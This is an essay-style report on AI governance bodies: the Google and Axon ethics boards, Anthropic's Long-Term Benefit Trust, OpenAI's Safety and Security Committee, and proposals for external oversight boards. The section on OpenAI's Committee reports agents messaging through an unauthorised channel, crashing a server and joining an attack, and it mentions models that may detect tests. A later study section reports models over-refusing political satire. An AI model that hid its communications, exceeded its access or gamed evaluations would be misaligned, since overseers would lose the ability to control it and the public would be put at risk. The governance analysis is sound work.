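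Google might reasonably have wanted a conservative such as James among its advisers, since its products reach people of every political opinion and Walker had promised "diverse perspectives". Staff argued that someone with her record should not advise on whether AI treats minorities fairly. Google had picked the members itself and announced them as a finished list, so it could not point to agreed criteria or an outside selection panel when people objected.

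Cancelling its AI ethics board brought Google about a week of bad publicity. Google also lost outside advice on subjects that, according to Piper (2019) in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, included military uses of AI and AI's usefulness to authoritarian states. Google cancelled the board under pressure from its employees, whose work it needed. The member who resigned had little to do with the decision.

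### Axon's AI Ethics Board

Axon formed its board in 2018, and by 2022 its twelve members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. They could see more than Google's council would have. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) describes an "unparalleled view" of the products Axon was considering and those it already made. Members could also inform the public about these products. Axon did not have to follow the board's advice and had sometimes rejected it.

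The arrangement worked fairly well for four years. In 2019 the board advised Axon not to put face recognition on its body cameras, and Axon agreed. The company also withdrew a tool for collecting social media data and supported legislation to control the use of licence plate readers, all without any board member having to resign.

The dispute in 2022 was about a drone that could fire a Taser. Axon had first approached the board more than a year earlier about a small trial of the drone, which police would use only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. The members voted 8–4 against the trial. Knowing that Axon might go ahead anyway, they worked out what controls would be needed if it did, and had begun writing a public report.

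On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced a much larger plan, to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and link them to surveillance cameras. The board had never considered this use. Barry Friedman, the board's chair, told The Markup (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had "begged" Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, not to announce the plan without consulting the board, as its operating principles required.

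The board criticised the plan publicly, and Smith said he was pressing ahead. On Sunday 5 June one member told Reuters that he and eight others were resigning. Later that day Axon announced that it was pausing the project (Dastin and Dave, 2022, *Axon halts Taser drone work*). Only eight members had voted against the original trial, so at least one of the nine who resigned had supported it. Those who left objected to Axon bypassing them as well as to the drone.

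### Did resigning work?

People sometimes argue that public resignation is the only real sanction an advisory board has, and the events of that week support this view. Axon went ahead despite the vote, the private pleas and the public criticism, and stopped when most of the board resigned.

But the public objected too. EFF (2022), a digital rights group, thanked the many people who had protested on social media, and Axon attributed its decision to "feedback" without saying whose. EFF was not neutral, since one of its lawyers had sat on the board in a personal capacity, but the public anger was real. It might have led to the same pause a few days later even without the resignations.

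Axon also gave up little by pausing. Friedman said in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) that the company was at least a couple of years from having anything to deploy. Axon described the drone as an idea rather than a product in its statement on the pause, according to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022).

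Axon paused the Taser drone project but did not cancel it. By April 2023 the company was again writing about robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. That September it told The Markup that the Taser drone was still in its research pipeline, although it had no such product for sale. The resignations probably hastened the pause, but they did not change what Axon wanted to build.

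The resignations did no visible damage to Axon's business. Its shares had risen nearly 6 percent when it announced the drone. Its annual sales nearly doubled between 2022 and 2024, to more than $2 billion, according to Covering Companies' *Axon trades Tasers for tech in software and AI push* (2025), and its revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was about $900 million, according to figures in Critical Communications Review (2026). Axon might have grown even faster with its board intact, but there is no sign that many police forces stopped buying from it. Friedman said the board had tried from the start to persuade Axon that its real customer was the community a police force serves, and had found it "a painful struggle".

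Some investors objected. The Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes alternatives to violence, filed a shareholder proposal to end the drone work, citing Axon's failure to consult its advisers. Axon opposed the proposal, arguing that armed drones could replace police gunfire in many cases.

A resignation hurts a company when it prompts people the company depends on to act. Google's staff could put that pressure on the company, and did so without the council's help. Axon's departing members had to hope that police forces, investors or legislators would act on their warning. One of them, the law professor Ryan Calo, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop" because commercial interests can easily override ethical advice.

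Members can also sanction a company by publishing reports, and they can do so more than once. Axon's board had published reports for years, and the members who resigned issued another in January 2023. It said that any armed drone should require approval from local lawmakers and that a human should make every decision to use force. But by then the former members could no longer see what Axon was developing. The Markup found that the board's earlier reports had also disappeared from Axon's website.

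Axon had meanwhile set up a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, in September 2022. It advises on "a limited number of products per year". An Axon executive vice president led it, and The Markup could find no public reports from it or operating principles for it. Axon still called the council "independent" that November in a press release, *Connected for Safety* (2026). The mass resignation had let Axon replace a board that criticised it publicly with one that had made no public criticism, as far as The Markup could tell.

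### Face recognition in Edmonton

In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition on up to 50 officers. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) said that no other force in the world had tested these cameras. The system looked for people with outstanding warrants for serious crimes and for 6,341 others police had flagged, for example as violent or likely to escape, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*. Officers reviewed the matches later instead of receiving alerts on the street, according to EFF.

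Friedman said Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Sentinel Colorado, that police should not use such technology without "some clear indication of the benefits". According to the Daily Herald, Smith replied that the trial was "early-stage field research", not a product launch, and would show what safeguards the cameras needed.

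Smith has a point, because a company can't learn how a camera performs on a dark street without trying it on one. Delaying the alerts also made a wrongful stop less likely. But a technical trial can show that the cameras recognise faces without showing that they make the public safer, and the people they scanned had not volunteered. In 2019 Friedman's board was able to raise such objections before Axon acted, but this time he raised them in the press, after the cameras were in use. Axon had followed the board's advice for six years, including more than three after most of the board's members had left.

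## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The advisers at DeepMind Health, Google and Axon could object to a decision but had no power to stop it. Two AI developers have set up bodies with legal power. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust ("the Trust") elects a majority of the company's directors, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee ("the Committee") can delay or halt the release of a model. Such powers may be limited in practice. In 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, but he returned within a week.

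### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an independent review later found that trust had broken down, but people still dispute exactly what happened.

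OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Altman, but it gave in and reinstated him. An AI developer depends on researchers, investors and suppliers of computing power, all of whom can leave. If most of OpenAI's researchers had followed Altman to another company, the directors would have kept legal control of OpenAI, but the researchers would have built the same technology outside the board's control. Refusing to reinstate him could have left the directors with less influence over AI than giving in.

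Employees who believed a model was dangerous could also threaten to leave, which would help a board that wanted to delay it. A board's real power therefore depends partly on whether it can persuade the staff, and the board's remark about Altman's candour gave OpenAI's employees very little information about what he had done wrong.

### How Anthropic's Trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Stockholders still elect the directors of most such companies, so a director who puts the public purpose ahead of profit may lose the next election. Anthropic created the Trust to protect some of its directors from that pressure.

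The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which Anthropic added to its charter after an early funding round. Class T pays nothing and generally carries no vote on other matters, but its holder can elect and remove certain directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the number of these directors was to rise from one to two and then to three on a five-seat board as time passed and Anthropic met certain milestones. The board now has seven seats, and the Trust fills four.

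| Seats | Who elected them before the stock market listing | Who elects them now | Directors on 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The Trust | The Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |
| 2 | Common stockholders | Stockholders, with 50.1% of the votes held by the founders | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| 1 | Preferred stockholders | Stockholders, with 50.1% of the votes held by the founders | Yasmin Razavi |

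*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous author who read the company's charter, lists Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell worked in the Trump White House, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis.

When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board. The Trust is entitled to a majority, but by 7 October it no longer had one because it had not replaced Jay Kreps, who resigned in May 2026. Its appointees then held three of the six filled seats. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. He would have decided the matter if the Trust's three directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it.

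### The trustees

The Trust is meant to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in Anthropic. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with" the company.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had four trustees on 21 October 2026, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). The chair is Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

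Cuéllar's move shows a gap in the Trust's independence. A trustee with no shares in Anthropic may still hope for a job there, which could make them reluctant to confront its managers. There is no sign that this affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee, but requiring former trustees to wait some years before working for the company would remove the doubt.

Anthropic's role in choosing trustees is another weakness, although a smaller one than Meta's power over the Oversight Board's trustees. A body that picks its own members can also become too uniform. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, describes the Trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees' careers support this description. All four have run or advised large institutions, but none made their name in AI safety, so they would probably need outside help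 to judge whether a model was too dangerous to release.

The trustees also need to learn about such a model in time. Anthropic has to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, according to loops. An ordinary release to customers is neither of these. Trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions, but they may depend on what managers or directors choose to tell them.

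### How the Trust could stop a release

If the trustees concluded that Anthropic was about to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, they could ask the four directors they appoint to vote against the release. If those directors refused, the Trust could remove them and elect others, and the new majority could order the chief executive to stop. If he ignored the order, the board could dismiss him. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust has no disclosed power to dismiss him itself.

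This takes time, especially if the trustees first have to find people willing to serve. It would also be a public confrontation much like OpenAI's in 2023, and employees would have to choose a side.

The Trust may have a quicker option. It can block important decisions itself, under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Which decisions it can block matters, because a veto over selling the company would not stop a dangerous release.

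The Trust is known to have used its power only to appoint directors. Kahn and loops both describe how the Trust works, but neither mentions it removing a director or blocking a decision. Trustees may have changed Anthropic's plans through private advice, but outsiders can't tell.

### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company priced the 980 million shares on offer at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The public can now own part of the company but has little say in how it is run.

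The Trust keeps its four board seats. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each remaining founder gets one vote on how to use that share. If a simple majority decides, four founders can outvote all other stockholders combined on those matters.

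Because the Trust controls a majority of the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some of its rules, including the requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard. Narasimhan and Liddell, both appointed by the Trust, make up a separate safety and risk committee. Six companies promised board committees in the White House accord of September 2026.

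Once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups whose terms end in different years. This will make it harder for a hostile buyer to replace the directors quickly.

These arrangements protect Anthropic well from impatient investors. Stockholders who want a faster release can sell their shares, but they can't elect a board to deliver it. The founders are in a much stronger position. Each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, including some stock options, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. If a safety delay cut the share price by a tenth, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper, while the trustees would lose nothing. The Trust therefore matters most when the trustees disagree with the founders, but its power is least certain in those cases.

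### Who can overrule the Trust

An override clause lets someone outside a body cancel its decisions, change its powers or abolish it. Before the listing, AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected that Anthropic's stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" the Trust on terms the company had not published. It argued that Anthropic had therefore not shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

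loops looked for the override in the company's charter and did not find one. The charter allowed Class T to become ordinary stock only if the Trust agreed, along with large majorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the Trust must be in the Trust's own agreement, which was not public in early October. Nor was a separate voting agreement that the Trust had apparently signed, which might limit whom it can appoint as a director.

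Mowshowitz concluded from the share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The prospectus creates a special class of stock for employees, Class E, which votes only on certain matters, and overruling the Trust may well be one of them.

If Mowshowitz is right, the override partly answers AI Lab Watch's objection, because outside investors can't abolish the Trust without the founders' support. But it also means the Trust can restrain Anthropic's managers only when some founders or a good part of the staff agree with it. OpenAI's board was in a similar position in practice in 2023. Anthropic's structure would turn the employees' informal leverage into a vote, which would let them reject a decision without having to leave.

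An override may be reasonable, because trustees who choose their own successors and whom nobody can remove might become careless or eccentric, and a company could be stuck with them for decades. In its filing, Anthropic defends the provisions under which the Trust's or the founders' special stock could end as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". It also describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Standard reports that directors would still have to follow the company's rules on its public purpose even if someone not bound by the mission obtained the Trust's stock.

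That is a reasonable defence of having an override, but it doesn't justify keeping the terms secret. An override that needs nine-tenths of the votes is a safeguard for emergencies, but if a bare majority were enough, the Trust could do little more than advise.

### OpenAI's Committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in 2024. Its chair, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder listed three other members when OpenAI made the group an independent board committee: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Senior managers brief the Committee on safety evaluations of major new models.

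In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. Several of these strengthened the Committee:

- The Committee belongs to the Foundation's board and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release.
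- The company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions.
- Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend all of the company's board meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who did not sit on the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).
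- The company has to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.

The Committee can act faster than Anthropic's Trust because Kolter and his colleagues can delay a model they think is unsafe without first replacing any directors. The undertakings also require OpenAI to notify the attorneys general before significant changes to its governance, which makes the Committee harder to replace quietly than Axon's ethics board was.

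Not For Private Gain, a group of critics who had campaigned against OpenAI's plans, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the result was contrary to the company's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal. One of the main reasons the group saw an improvement was the Committee's power to halt a release.

### When the Committee has used its power

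The best evidence is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the Committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a later report by the same critics, Kolter added that he had met no resistance.

This is more than anyone has documented for Anthropic's Trust, and it shows that the Committee does more than receive briefings. But Kolter doesn't say which models were delayed, for how long, or what worried the Committee. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI respects the Committee, or that the delays did little harm to its business. OpenAI's response would reveal much more about the Committee's power if the Committee held back a flagship model for three months while a competitor released one.

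The Committee's role in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is unclear. Not For Private Gain describes decisions over several weeks that a safety committee might have wanted to review. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since 12 May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

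Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the Committee heard about the earlier incidents. OpenAI has said that the Committee will oversee the company's investigation of the attack, which is useful, but the harm came from models in testing, before there was a release for the Committee to halt. The Committee's remit also covers development, so it could have asked for the tests to stop if someone had told it about them.

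OpenAI announced a slowdown in training on 18 August, partly because its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain attributes this pause to the company and does not mention any role for the Committee. In late September, after that report was written, OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models when a research model gained limited access to the internet. It is unclear whether the Committee requested, approved or only heard about either pause. If managers chose the pauses themselves, they are not evidence that the Committee can impose one.

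### Objections to the Committee

Kolter and his colleagues are part-time board members who oversee a company that trains and tests models continuously. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to this work, although it had hired people to make grants. OpenAI may be lending the Committee employees under its agreement to provide resources, but the agreement is not public. Without its own staff, the Committee depends on OpenAI's safety teams to report problems, so the departure of several senior safety employees in 2026 probably made its work harder.

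OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, described the Foundation's role differently when he testified in the same lawsuit. He called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Taylor was answering a question about whether the Foundation employed safety researchers, and it makes sense for those researchers to work at the company, where the models are. But a committee that checks their conclusions needs at least a few experts who don't report to the company's managers.

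The Foundation's board and the company's board also overlap almost completely. In September 2026, Kolter was still the only Foundation director not on the company's board. Everyone else on the Committee therefore also helped run the company whose releases they reviewed. OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince as directors in July, but they joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The deadline for a second Foundation director without a seat on the company's board was in late October.

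In principle, the overlap matters less than it would elsewhere, because the company's directors must also ignore profit when they decide safety questions. In practice, people find it hard to set aside concerns from other meetings, and a director who has just approved a revenue forecast knows how a three-month delay would affect it.

All of this is difficult to assess because OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the Committee its right of approval, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, does not mention the Committee's power to stop a release, so an engineer who followed it carefully could overlook the strongest check on the company.

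OpenAI was reportedly planning its own stock market listing for 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm that the Committee's contractual rights would remain in force after a listing.

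## Proposals for an outside oversight board for AI developers

Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's Committee are part of the structure of the companies they oversee. In 2026, members of Meta's Oversight Board proposed that AI developers also answer to an outside board based on some of the same principles as theirs.

### What the Board's members propose

Yoshino and Lemos made the most detailed proposal, in July. They want overseers who are independent of the company and come from many parts of the world. The overseers should apply standards that the company can't change when they become inconvenient, and should publish their decisions with reasons. Like Meta's Oversight Board, the board would issue both binding decisions and recommendations, and the company would have to respond publicly to each. The board would also have a duty to act, which should make it harder for the board to avoid awkward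 cases.

Yoshino and Lemos require outside standards, but they would accept rules that the company wrote itself if it committed to them in advance, as well as human rights law, which Meta's board uses. Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models, a public statement of the principles they should follow, might therefore qualify.

Suzanne Nossel, another member of Meta's board, thinks that document falls well short. Her *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* describes it as "about vibes, not rights". It gives Claude's users no rights, and nobody outside Anthropic can enforce it. Her *Tying Tech to the Mast* (September 2026) draws on her experience on Meta's board to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The title alludes to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before he could hear the Sirens. The comparison implies that a developer should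 give up some control before it has a lucrative model to release.

The Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to AI developers dated 1 October, begins with the developers' own warnings to policymakers and the public. Later that month, Evelyn Aswad, one of the Board's co-chairs, questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether Anthropic's plan to let outsiders evaluate its models would amount to meaningful oversight.

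These members agree on independence, but Yoshino and Lemos concentrate on how to build the board, while Nossel starts with what users could demand from the company. A board could meet all of Yoshino and Lemos's conditions and still apply a document that gives users no grounds for appeal. Julie Owono, one of the Board's original members, doubts that any single body would be enough. In Just Security, she called for several layers of oversight, including independent boards, campaign groups, academic laboratories and user councils.

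All of these authors have an interest in the idea's success. Carozza (2026), in *What We’re Working on Next*, announced that the Board was expanding its work to the wider technology industry, particularly AI. A second client could bring new funding and more credibility while Meta seems to be reconsidering its relationship with the Board, as *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* points out. The members know more than almost anyone about running such a body, so their advice deserves attention, but they were unlikely to conclude that their model doesn't suit AI.

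### Why no other company has joined

Meta hoped that other platforms would eventually use its Oversight Board. In *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), a podcast interview with two legal scholars, Yoshino explained why they didn't. Companies worried about sharing confidential information with a body they associated with Meta, and they didn't want to give a competitor the credit. They also had no need to join, because the Board publishes its rulings, and some told Yoshino that they read these and happily free ride.

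If he were starting again, Yoshino would have many companies fund oversight from the beginning, and would divide the work among more than one body so that none became too powerful. He expects that if a single developer founds a board and then invites its rivals to join, they will refuse, and each company will then need its own board.

Free riding may be less of a problem for AI. Every social media company can use a ruling on what counts as incitement, but developer B would learn little about its own model from a ruling that developer A's model is safe. B would have to submit its own model to benefit. The other two objections would remain, and confidentiality would matter more because the board would see unreleased products.

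Yoshino's greatest worry is that nobody will set up a board until AI causes a crisis comparable to the ones that led Meta to create its own. Klonick said other platforms had considered boards and decided their reputations weren't suffering badly enough. OpenAI and Anthropic did respond to the accidents of summer 2026, but by expanding their work with outside evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Evaluators test models and report what they find, but they don't normally decide whether a company may release a model.

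### The study of ten models

The Oversight Board has begun to examine AI developers without being invited. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested whether language models are less likely to criticise governments that punish criticism.

In March 2026 the researchers put seven requests about each of ten places to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Five of the places actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place the researchers chose four targets, such as a named leader or the government in general, and they made every request five times. Of the 14,000 requests, 13,524 produced a usable response.

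The main result comes from two of the seven types of request, for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 14 percent of these requests when they concerned permissive governments and 34 percent when they concerned restrictive ones, with up to 2,000 requests in each group. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand and cited Thai law against insulting the monarch, although the researchers were using an Australian internet address.

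The models refused to give opinions about equally often for both groups. When they did answer, they were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, often because of the danger. That is sensible advice for someone in Saudi Arabia and hardly censorship. But the danger to protesters doesn't explain refusals to write a limerick as well.

The researchers counted refusals carefully, and their software agreed with human reviewers on 97 percent of a separate sample. The comparison between countries is less reliable. Repeating a request shows how consistent a model is, but there were only five countries on each side, so one or two unusual ones could account for much of the gap. The Board also made its requests only in English. It acknowledges that it can't tell whether the pattern comes from training data, deliberate restrictions or something else.

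The Board called on AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models' answers and to tell users when a legal restriction has influenced a response. Engadget noted in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* that the Board had no formal way to influence the companies it tested and that none besides Meta had publicly shown interest in working with it. Several AI companies did not immediately reply to questions about the study, according to the Associated Press' *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*.

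An outside body can do this kind of research without permission because anyone can pay to send questions to a commercial model. It could not use the same method to find out what a model did in a company's private tests or whether managers ignored a warning.

### Does the model carry over?

Meta can restore a post that it wrongly removed, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. Many of the most capable models, however, run only on servers that the developer or its partners control, so the company can withdraw them. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, cite Anthropic's suspension of its newest models in June.

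A board could review some models after release and still prevent further harm, but it could not undo an attack already carried out with a model's help. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance and compensation work only when someone can pay for the damage afterwards, so a technology that might cause a catastrophe needs approval in advance. The board would have to rule before release on at least the models with the most dangerous abilities.

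Secrecy is harder to deal with. Anyone can read a disputed post and judge the Board's ruling, but if a board ruled on a model and withheld the dangerous details, the public would have to trust its description of the evidence.

Technology can reduce how much the company and its examiners reveal to each other. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see, while Google kept the model's weights hidden from the testers. The testers still had to trust Google for part of the process. The method only helps with testing a model, and a board would also want to read incident records and question employees.

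An oversight board also needs a standard to apply. Human rights law gives detailed guidance on when a company may restrict speech. It also protects life, but it doesn't specify what probability of a catastrophe a company may impose on everyone else. Klonick raised a version of this problem with Yoshino, contrasting the users' rights that Meta's board protects with the "safety of humanity" that concerns Anthropic's Trust. Yoshino replied that AI needs both approaches, and that the principles he wants to transfer are about the structure of governance more than individual rights. That is a good defence of the structure, but it doesn't settle which standard a board should apply.

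The most practical approach is for the board to hold a developer to its own promises, as Yoshino and Lemos would allow. If a company has promised not to release a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, the board only has to decide whether a model exceeds that limit. People will disagree about what "substantial" means, though, and the promise offers little protection if the company can weaken it before the next release.

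### A ruling within 30 days

A developer could ask a board whether it may release a new model and promise to obey any ruling the board issues within 30 days. Meta's Oversight Board has the same time limit for its expedited cases, which concern individual posts.

| Days | What the board would need | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Evidence: the company's test results, incident records and safety plans | The company leaves out an incident, or the board doesn't know what to request |
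| 6–20 | Expertise: specialists in biology, hacking and AI behaviour, with computing power and access to the model without its safeguards | The specialists depend on the company for work, or the model recognises the tests and behaves better |
| 21–27 | A standard: a written limit on acceptable risk | The limit is vague and the specialists disagree about whether the model exceeds it |
| 28–30 | Power to forbid the release or attach conditions | The company ignores the ruling, or the deadline passes without one |
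| After release | Power to reopen the case and order a withdrawal | Nobody reports new problems, or others already have copies |

The board would first struggle to know what a company hadn't shown it. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public learned of that summer's hacking failures only because the companies disclosed them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them. The board would need a contractual right to read incident records and question staff. It would also need the power to pause its review deadline until the documents arrived, because a company could otherwise deliver the most damaging one just before the deadline.

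Developers already show outsiders some of this evidence. In 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report.

Even complete records might arrive too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It proposes placing outside evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, but the argument is persuasive. With such evaluators, the board would already have months of observations on day 1.

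More time for testing would help too, because 15 days of tests can rule out only fairly common failures. If the specialists ran 100 copies of the model around the clock and each trial took an hour, they would complete 36,000 trials. If none failed, the specialists could be about 95 percent confident that the model failed less than once in 12,000 tasks. If customers gave it 12 million tasks a day, up to 1,000 of those might still fail.

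This calculation rests on the generous assumption that the trials resemble real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test settings. The board could therefore approve a release to a small group of customers first and reopen the case if problems appeared.

Meta's Oversight Board consists largely of experts on speech and human rights, and a similar group could not evaluate tests of an AI model's biological risks on its own. It could hire specialists, but their independence could depend on who chose and paid them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to developers choosing their own auditors and proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that insurers would lose money if they misjudged a risk.

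A board with its own fund could choose the specialists itself. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, suggests suitable rules. Evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer and receive no payment that depends on their findings. Developers should admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Those disagreements would help the board see where the evidence was weak, but the board would still have to make the decision.

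By day 30 the board would depend on the company keeping its promise. Yoshino's best evidence that companies do this is a case in which Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove a speech by Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, because it considered the speech an incitement to violence. Meta complied, although it disagreed and risked having Facebook expelled from the country. A developer that had to hold back its flagship model might lose much more, so a promise alone is probably too weak. A contract that a court could enforce would be stronger.

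The rules would also have to settle what happens if the board misses its deadline. If the model is then approved automatically, the company gains by cooperating slowly with the review, but if the release stays blocked until the board decides, a divided board could delay a safe model indefinitely.

Meta's board has limited experience with decisions this large. In Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, Carozza said it had always been "a little bit of a fiction" that rulings on single posts were very meaningful in themselves. Yoshino similarly thinks the board's recommendations have had more influence than its binding rulings. A ruling on an AI model would be consequential in itself, and a board could not use a series of later cases to correct a mistake before people used the model.

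### Critics outside the Board

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, formerly led responsible AI work at Meta. She argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A binding ruling on release would be one such tool. But she also co-wrote a paper warning that companies may capture their overseers, and that industry proposals focus on catastrophes at the expense of civil rights.

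The ten-model study illustrates her point about civil rights, since a board that tested only whether models help with weapons would have missed that they refuse to write limericks about kings. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) makes a similar criticism of government testing. The research institute wants AI checked throughout its development and use, rather than frontier models examined once in a laboratory.

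Other critics think voluntary oversight can do harm by making legislation seem less urgent. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum post, argues that evaluations make sense only when regulations require companies to act on the results, and that they draw effort away from passing such regulations. Before he joined Meta's board, Yoshino worried that he would become a "heat shield" for the company. He told Frazier and colleagues that he had seen no evidence of the Board slowing regulation, and mentioned the European Union's Digital Services Act, which passed anyway. One law is weak evidence, because nobody knows what legislators elsewhere would have done without the Board.

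## Self-regulation in nuclear power and the chemical industry

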